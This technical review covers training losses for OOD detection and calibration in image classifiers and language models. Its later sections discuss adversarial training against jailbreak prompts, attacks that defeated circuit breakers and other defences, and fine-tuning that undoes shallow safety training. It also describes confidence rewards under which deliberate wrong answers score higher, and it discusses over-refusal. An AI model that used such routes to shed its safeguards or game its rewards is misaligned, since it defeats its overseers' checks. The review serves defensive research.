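The main objection to outlier exposure is that it may teach a network to recognise only one collection of outliers. The first version of OpenOOD made this problem worse because its auxiliary and test images shared classes, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 keeps the classes separate, but the images can still come from the same source. For the CIFAR networks, the auxiliary images come from ImageNet classes outside Tiny-ImageNet, which is one of the two near test sets.

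The pattern of gains fits the objection. With a CIFAR-100 network, outlier exposure raised AUROC by 0.080 on near images and 0.037 on far ones. With 200 ImageNet classes, and the other 800 as auxiliary data, AUROC rose by 0.015 on near images and fell by 0.011 on far ones. The near gain for CIFAR-100 may also come mostly from Tiny-ImageNet, one of the two near sets. The other is CIFAR-10, and in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure raised a CIFAR-100 network's AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images only from 0.754 to 0.757. A network trained on 365 kinds of scene likewise improved only from 0.615 to 0.631 at detecting 69 other kinds.

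The outliers used in training don't always need to resemble the test images. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a house-number classifier to natural photographs, and it became better at recognising emojis and letters as unfamiliar. Variety among the outliers mattered more than quantity. When they exposed a CIFAR-10 network to classes from CIFAR-100, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.785 with 10 classes, 0.851 with 30 and 0.853 with 50. A sample of 50,000 images from the 80 million images worked almost as well as larger samples. A varied auxiliary set helps with many unfamiliar inputs, but much less with new classes that closely resemble the known ones.

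Synthetic outliers would avoid the need to collect images, but results have been mixed. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to training images, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Training on images from a generative adversarial network, an early type of image generator, raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, and fine-tuning on real images then raised it to 0.972. On OpenOOD, VOS, a later method of synthesising outliers, performed about the same as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.877 on near images and 0.908 on far ones. NPOS, another such method, did well on far images with 200 ImageNet classes (0.945) but worse than ordinary training on near ones (0.794).

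Another option is to change the outliers' labels instead of the images. *AOE* recalibrates these labels and reports improvements over several forms of outlier exposure, most clearly on some of the far out-of-distribution test sets.

### Side effects of label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing can improve accuracy and calibration while making detection of unfamiliar inputs worse. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that smoothing harmed detection at every strength tested, and that stronger smoothing did more harm. This may be because the smoothed loss contains the term α · CE(uniform, p), which is the outlier exposure penalty applied to familiar images, and so trains the network to treat known inputs a little like unknown ones.

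The broadest evidence on training methods comes from Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network. Beyond that, it declined slightly on average (a rank correlation of −0.08), but markedly for some detectors. Strong regularisation, including methods that blend training images and their labels, narrowed the range of the largest logits and compressed the features, which made familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

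The effect of label smoothing also depends on the detector. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that smoothing usually improves detectors that measure how far an input's features lie from those of its nearest training examples. Smoothing pulls each class into a tight cluster, as Müller and colleagues showed, so an input that falls between clusters may be easier to detect even if the network classifies it with high confidence.

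Tight clusters come at the cost of information about which wrong classes an image resembles, and some recent detectors rely on exactly that information. If a network says "dog" but gives wolves and coyotes low scores, the input is suspicious. RankOOD, a method from this family, first trains a network with cross-entropy and works out a typical ranking π of all the classes for each label. It then trains a second network with the loss

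−Σ_i log [exp(z_π(i)) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(z_π(j))]

The first term of RankOOD's loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The second term treats the second-ranked class as the correct answer among the remaining classes, and so on down the ranking. RankOOD uses the same ranking for every image of a given class, such as dog, which can reduce accuracy. Denipitiyage and colleagues' method, PL-KD, instead uses the probabilities that a first network assigns to each image. PL-KD raised accuracy by up to 5.3 points over RankOOD. On CIFAR-10, its false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate was roughly half that of cross-entropy.

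The evidence for focal loss is weaker. Mukhoti and colleagues reported that it could improve detection when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set, while temperature scaling did not. Their unfamiliar inputs were house numbers and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but the corrupted images still belong to known classes. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) found almost no difference between losses when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.861 for both focal loss and cross-entropy and 0.866 for the Brier score. Its cross-entropy results on house numbers had a standard deviation of 0.034 between runs, so small differences on that test set mean little.

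### Side effects of adversarial training

Adversarial training with strong attacks tends to make networks worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks detected unfamiliar images less well than ordinary networks, while those trained against ℓ2 attacks were generally comparable. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) found that training an ImageNet network against weak ℓ2 attacks hardly affected its detection, but training against strong ones made it much worse.

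Krumpl and colleagues attribute part of the harm to smaller logit margins, which bring the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images closer together. The harm isn't inevitable, since one network that Croce and colleagues tested was trained for both robust accuracy and worst-case detection, and it did better than the others.

### Pretrained vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP change what counts as unfamiliar. A model pretrained on a wide range of images has probably seen lorries, so a lorry is unfamiliar only because it isn't on the user's list of labels. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) describes several detectors that exploit this. MCM scores an image by how well it matches the listed labels, without further training. NegLabel adds words that aren't on the list, called negative labels. If a picture given to a classifier of dog breeds matches "lorry" better than any breed,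 the system can flag it. InterNeg improves the choice of these words. Negative labels play a similar role to the auxiliary images in outlier exposure, but they don't require retraining the network.

Researchers still use special losses in this setting. *Textual Training for the Hassle-Free Removal of Unwanted Visual Data* (2024) uses only text to train a detector for unwanted images. Its loss adds a focal term that gives more weight to examples closer to the wanted data.

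It is less clear whether outlier exposure or LogitNorm would improve a vision-language model. The OpenOOD comparisons of training losses use ResNets, and *GEODE* (2026), which reran many of the same methods, mainly used a ResNet-18. Gains on these networks may not carry over to a model whose pretraining already covers most of the test images.

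## Training objectives for language models

A language model is also a classifier trained with cross-entropy, but its classes are pieces of text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary given the text so far. Pretraining lowers

loss = −Σ_i log p(y_i | y_1, …, y_(i−1))

over a very large collection of text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so this is also cross-entropy over whole answers.

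Researchers measure a language model's confidence in several ways. For a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability the model assigns to the token A, B, C or D. For an open question, they can sample many answers, group them by meaning so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together, and use the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. They can also prompt the model to write a confidence score, such as 0.8, next to its answer. These measures can give different results, and training affects them differently.

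### Why pretraining gives calibrated answers

Błasiok and colleagues' argument about simple adjustments also applies to answers grouped by meaning, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) show in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose the wordings of a model's most common answer have a total probability of c. Multiply the probability of each of these wordings by e^τ and rescale so that everything sums to one. At τ = 0, the average loss changes with τ at the rate

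average confidence − accuracy

which is the same rule as for the logit gap of an image classifier. If the model gives its top answer 70% on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, which may differ by confidence level, lowers its expected loss.

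Training may still fail to find the adjustment. The model writes one token at a time, so to make every "Paris" answer less likely, it must change the probabilities of the first token. Before writing anything, it must therefore estimate how often its answer will be Paris. This estimate should be easy to learn for capital cities but hard for a maths problem that needs a page of working. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and only weaker versions have been proved.

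Nakkiran and colleagues tested the calibration of models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights in more than 650 evaluations. They used two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers per question. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. When the same models reasoned step by step on maths, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

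A calibrated model can still make things up. If the training data never mention someone's birthday, a calibrated model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, and whichever date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that for arbitrary facts like these, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but its output then no longer matches the distribution of the training text.

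Token-level calibration can also degrade over long outputs. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how a model's entropy per token starts out equal to its loss and then drifts upwards. Errors accumulate because the model is trained to continue real text but has to continue its own text when generating.

### How later training changes token probabilities

Developers train pretrained models further to make them follow instructions and reason better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training raises the probability of answers with higher rewards. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% gets an average reward of 0.52, while one that always gives A gets 0.60. The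 average reward is therefore highest when the model always gives A, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when the model assigns A a probability of 0.6.

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and the version fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example conversations were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation. That method trains on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, and its loss is not a proper scoring rule.

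A single temperature can repair some of this damage. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a model trained on human preferences looked very miscalibrated, but that dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tasks. The usual training objective suggests why. It subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, so the best new probabilities are proportional to

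(original probability) · exp(reward/β)

If the reward rose in proportion to the logarithm of the original probability, training would raise every probability to some power and rescale, and a temperature could undo this exactly. Real rewards won't follow this pattern so closely, and more intensive training may do damage that no temperature can correct. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for each token. They report that this method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier recalibration methods and kept the performance gains from preference training.

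### Label smoothing in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy can also make a model overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than their pretrained versions in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. This seems to conflict with the Mistral comparison, but the difference may come from preference training, which public instruction-tuned models often also go through, or from overfitting, which several passes over a small dataset can cause.

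Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, report that label smoothing can preserve calibration throughout fine-tuning but is much less effective in some settings. They attribute the weaker effect to limits on how overconfident models in those settings can become, which depend on the size of the vocabulary and of the model's internal vectors.

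With label smoothing, the gap between the correct logit and the others that minimizes the loss grows with vocabulary size. At a smoothing strength of 0.1, this gap is 14.0 for 128,000 tokens, compared with 4.5 for ten classes. A model that reached this minimum would give 10% of its probability to tokens that are nearly all nonsense in context, so about one token in ten would be random if it sampled text directly from these probabilities. This matters little for a multiple-choice test, but for longer text the developer would need to exclude unlikely tokens. Smoothing also takes more memory, because the loss uses the probability of every token instead of only the correct one. Huang and colleagues wrote custom code to reduce this memory use.

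### Rewarding stated confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states its confidence, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whether the stated confidence is 1.0 or 0.2, so this reward does not discourage confident errors.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier term. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

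reward = r − (q − r)²

When the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model's average reward is 0.36 when it states a confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 when it states 1.0. The model maximizes its average reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model still has an incentive to find the answer most likely to be right.

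Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on HotpotQA, where each question comes with several paragraphs. They had removed some relevant paragraphs to make certain questions harder. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and the average over six other datasets. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
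|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an accuracy of 63% and an ECE of 0.37, which implies that it stated a confidence near 100% almost every time. Its AUROC of 0.50 was no better than chance, so recalibrating its stated confidences could not have separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

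However, the ECE figures overstate the benefit of the Brier term. Stating a confidence of 0.63 for every answer would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.233, and the model trained with the Brier term had a Brier score of 0.21. The token probabilities also had a slightly higher AUROC than that model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues used these probabilities without recalibration, and a simple correction fitted on held-out data might have made the probabilities a much stronger baseline.

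On maths problems, the Brier term lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. A second model trained to predict whether each answer was right did equally well on ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but this approach requires running two large models.

Adding the Brier term to the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt did. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis, and its responses were less than half as long as when it included the analysis.

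### Rewards that favour wrong answers

A confidence reward can give a deliberate error a higher score than a sincere attempt. With the Brier term alone, a model that has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence scores −0.24 on average. It would score 0 by writing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, identify which rewards have this flaw. They require that the average reward be highest when the model states the true probability, and that this highest average never fall as the chance of being right rises. The table gives the highest average reward for five schemes, where H(p) is the binary entropy, and the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training with each.

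| Reward | Best average reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | p² | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 2p² − p | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | p − H(p) | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

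With the Brier term doubled, an honest attempt receives less reward than a deliberate error when the chance of being right is below 50%. With the log term, the break-even point is about 65%. The accuracy losses on HotpotQA follow this pattern, as they are larger for the log term and, relative to the starting accuracy, larger on hard questions. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On BigMath, the same flawed rewards did little harm, so a bad incentive doesn't always change behaviour. A weaker log term, with a coefficient of about 0.19, caused no visible loss of accuracy on any dataset.

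A reward with sound incentives can still train a model poorly. A hybrid of the Brier and log terms met all of Tan and colleagues' conditions, but it left accuracy on easy DeepMath problems at 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for a reward based on correctness alone. They also found that rewards punishing overconfidence more than underconfidence generally produced less confident models, much as the choice of γ affects confidence with focal loss.

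Other recent work changes where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) applies the Brier reward to confidence stated during the reasoning as well as with the final answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that expressing confidence in words has drawbacks, and trains a differentiable readout instead. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) again uses sampled answers, with a reward that makes correct answers similar in meaning and keeps wrong ones varied, so that agreement between samples becomes a sign of correctness.

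### Penalising errors more than abstention

Instead of stating a confidence, a model can abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tests tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and then score a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

(p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, answering is always at least as good as abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

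A follow-up study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows that the scoring rule can change whether a method appears to help. The researchers asked four leading models of the time 4,326 factual questions, with and without a safeguard that generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard lowered ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. But when the prompt stated the scoring rule and each error carried a 1-point penalty, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same reversal. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

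Developers can use the same scoring as a training reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this with fixed rewards on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 41% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. A smaller Granite model abstained on every question with the same reward. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models rarely abstained at the start, so there were few abstentions to reward during training.

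*KARL* (2026) explains how a model can get stuck abstaining. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions have above-average rewards and become more likely. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and training on that question stops, even if the model could have learned to answer it.

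### One model for many thresholds

A fixed penalty for wrong answers suits only one level of caution. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single model for all thresholds by putting a random threshold t in each prompt and applying the penalty for that t. The model's behavior changed little with t, and it abstained too often even at t = 0.

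They had more success with stated confidence and derived a reward for it from the same scoring. Multiplying the scores by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is Damani and colleagues' Brier reward. Using this reward therefore amounts to training for all thresholds at once, weighted equally.

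*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with random thresholds to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group of four right and four wrong answers, the rewards are 1 and −1 at t = 0.5, and 1 and −9 at t = 0.9. After the division, both cases give +1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some information about t, and such groups were rare.

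The RLEC method leaves out the division, so the values in the example become ±1 and ±5. But penalties close to t = 1 are then large enough to dominate training, so RLEC multiplies all the rewards by (1 − t)^b and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. This factor is the same for every outcome at a given t, so it doesn't affect whether answering raises the expected reward.

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstentions from about 19% to 49% on average over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The method worked poorly on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a 30-billion-parameter version got 8.3% of answers right when forced to answer, and when it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was below the threshold by 0.37 on average.

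He et al. also compared RLEC with the Brier reward, using an external rule to abstain whenever the model's stated confidence was below t. They scored a right answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. The Brier reward did better with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236). At equal abstention rates, the larger models trained with the two methods made errors about equally often. RLEC's clearest advantage is finer control over abstention, because the model trained with the Brier reward only stated confidences in steps of 0.1.

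### Training against adversarial prompts

Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an adversarial prompt is one written to make the model comply anyway. The min-max objective from image classifiers doesn't carry over directly, because gradient steps can't gradually turn one token into another. However, the model's first layer replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and gradient steps can change that. The training objective becomes

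min over θ of E[max over δ in S of ℓ(θ, e(x) + δ, refusal)] + λ E[ℓ(θ, e(x'), helpful answer)]

where e(x) stands for the embeddings of a harmful request, x' is a harmless one and S limits the size of the change δ. A related method adds δ to the hidden activations of a later layer instead. Both avoid a slow search over possible texts, but the altered vectors usually correspond to no real text. A rewording can also move the embeddings much further than S allows, so resistance to small changes in the vectors doesn't guarantee resistance to new prompts.

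The second term is needed because a model trained only on refusals could satisfy the objective by refusing every request. Over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, is the counterpart of lost clean accuracy in image classifiers. An attack success rate means little without the over-refusal rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 30% to 5% prevents 25 harmful answers, but if it also raises over-refusal from 2% to 6%, it blocks 396 more harmless requests.

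Another kind of loss acts on the model's internal representations instead of its answers. Zou and colleagues proposed a version called circuit breakers in 2024. If h is the original model's hidden activation and h' the new model's, the loss is roughly

a · max(0, cos(h, h')) on harmful text + b · ‖h − h'‖ on harmless text

The first term of the loss falls to zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one, so the model can no longer use the representation that led to a harmful answer. The second term keeps behaviour on harmless text unchanged. Because the loss doesn't target particular prompts, its designers hoped it would also work against unfamiliar attacks.

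Later tests found defences weaker than first reported. Schwinn and Geisler reported in 2024 that a few changes to an attack on the embeddings raised its success rate against circuit-breaker models to 100%. That attack needs access to the model's weights, so someone with only a chat window can't use it. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences of several kinds and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Many of the early figures were low because the attacks were weak, as had happened with gradient masking in image classifiers.

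### Protecting the first tokens

Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can also weaken its safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) finds that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal usually begins. Later in the response, the model's token probabilities are close to those of the pretrained model. Fine-tuning that alters the first few tokens can therefore undo much of the protection.

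The paper's remedy is a fine-tuning loss that holds the early tokens near the original model. It multiplies the cross-entropy gradient of each token by

2 · [1 − σ(β_t · log(new probability / original probability))]

where σ is the logistic function and β_t sets the strength of the constraint at position t. The factor is 1 at the start of fine-tuning and shrinks as the new probability rises above the original one. Once the probability of a token has doubled, the factor is 0.40 at β_t = 2 but still 0.97 at β_t = 0.1. A large β_t on the first few tokens and a small one on the rest lets the model learn its new task while changing little about how its responses begin.

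*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses tokens by content instead of position. It compares the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its pretrained version assign on harmful questions, picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most, and constrains the model's confidence in them during fine-tuning. Both methods protect a model's existing safety training, so they can't make it resist prompts that already bypassed that training before fine-tuning.

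### Open questions from image classifiers

Several findings about image classifiers still need testing on language models. One open question is whether label smoothing makes a language model's confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, as it does for image classifiers. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) describes ordinary label smoothing, margin-based smoothing and a confidence penalty for language models, so it should be possible to test all three for this effect.

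It is unclear how training against adversarial prompts affects calibration in language models. Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less confident, but a language model trained to refuse has a different target, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered correctly. Testing the effect on calibration would require measuring stated confidence and token probabilities separately on harmless questions, before and after training.
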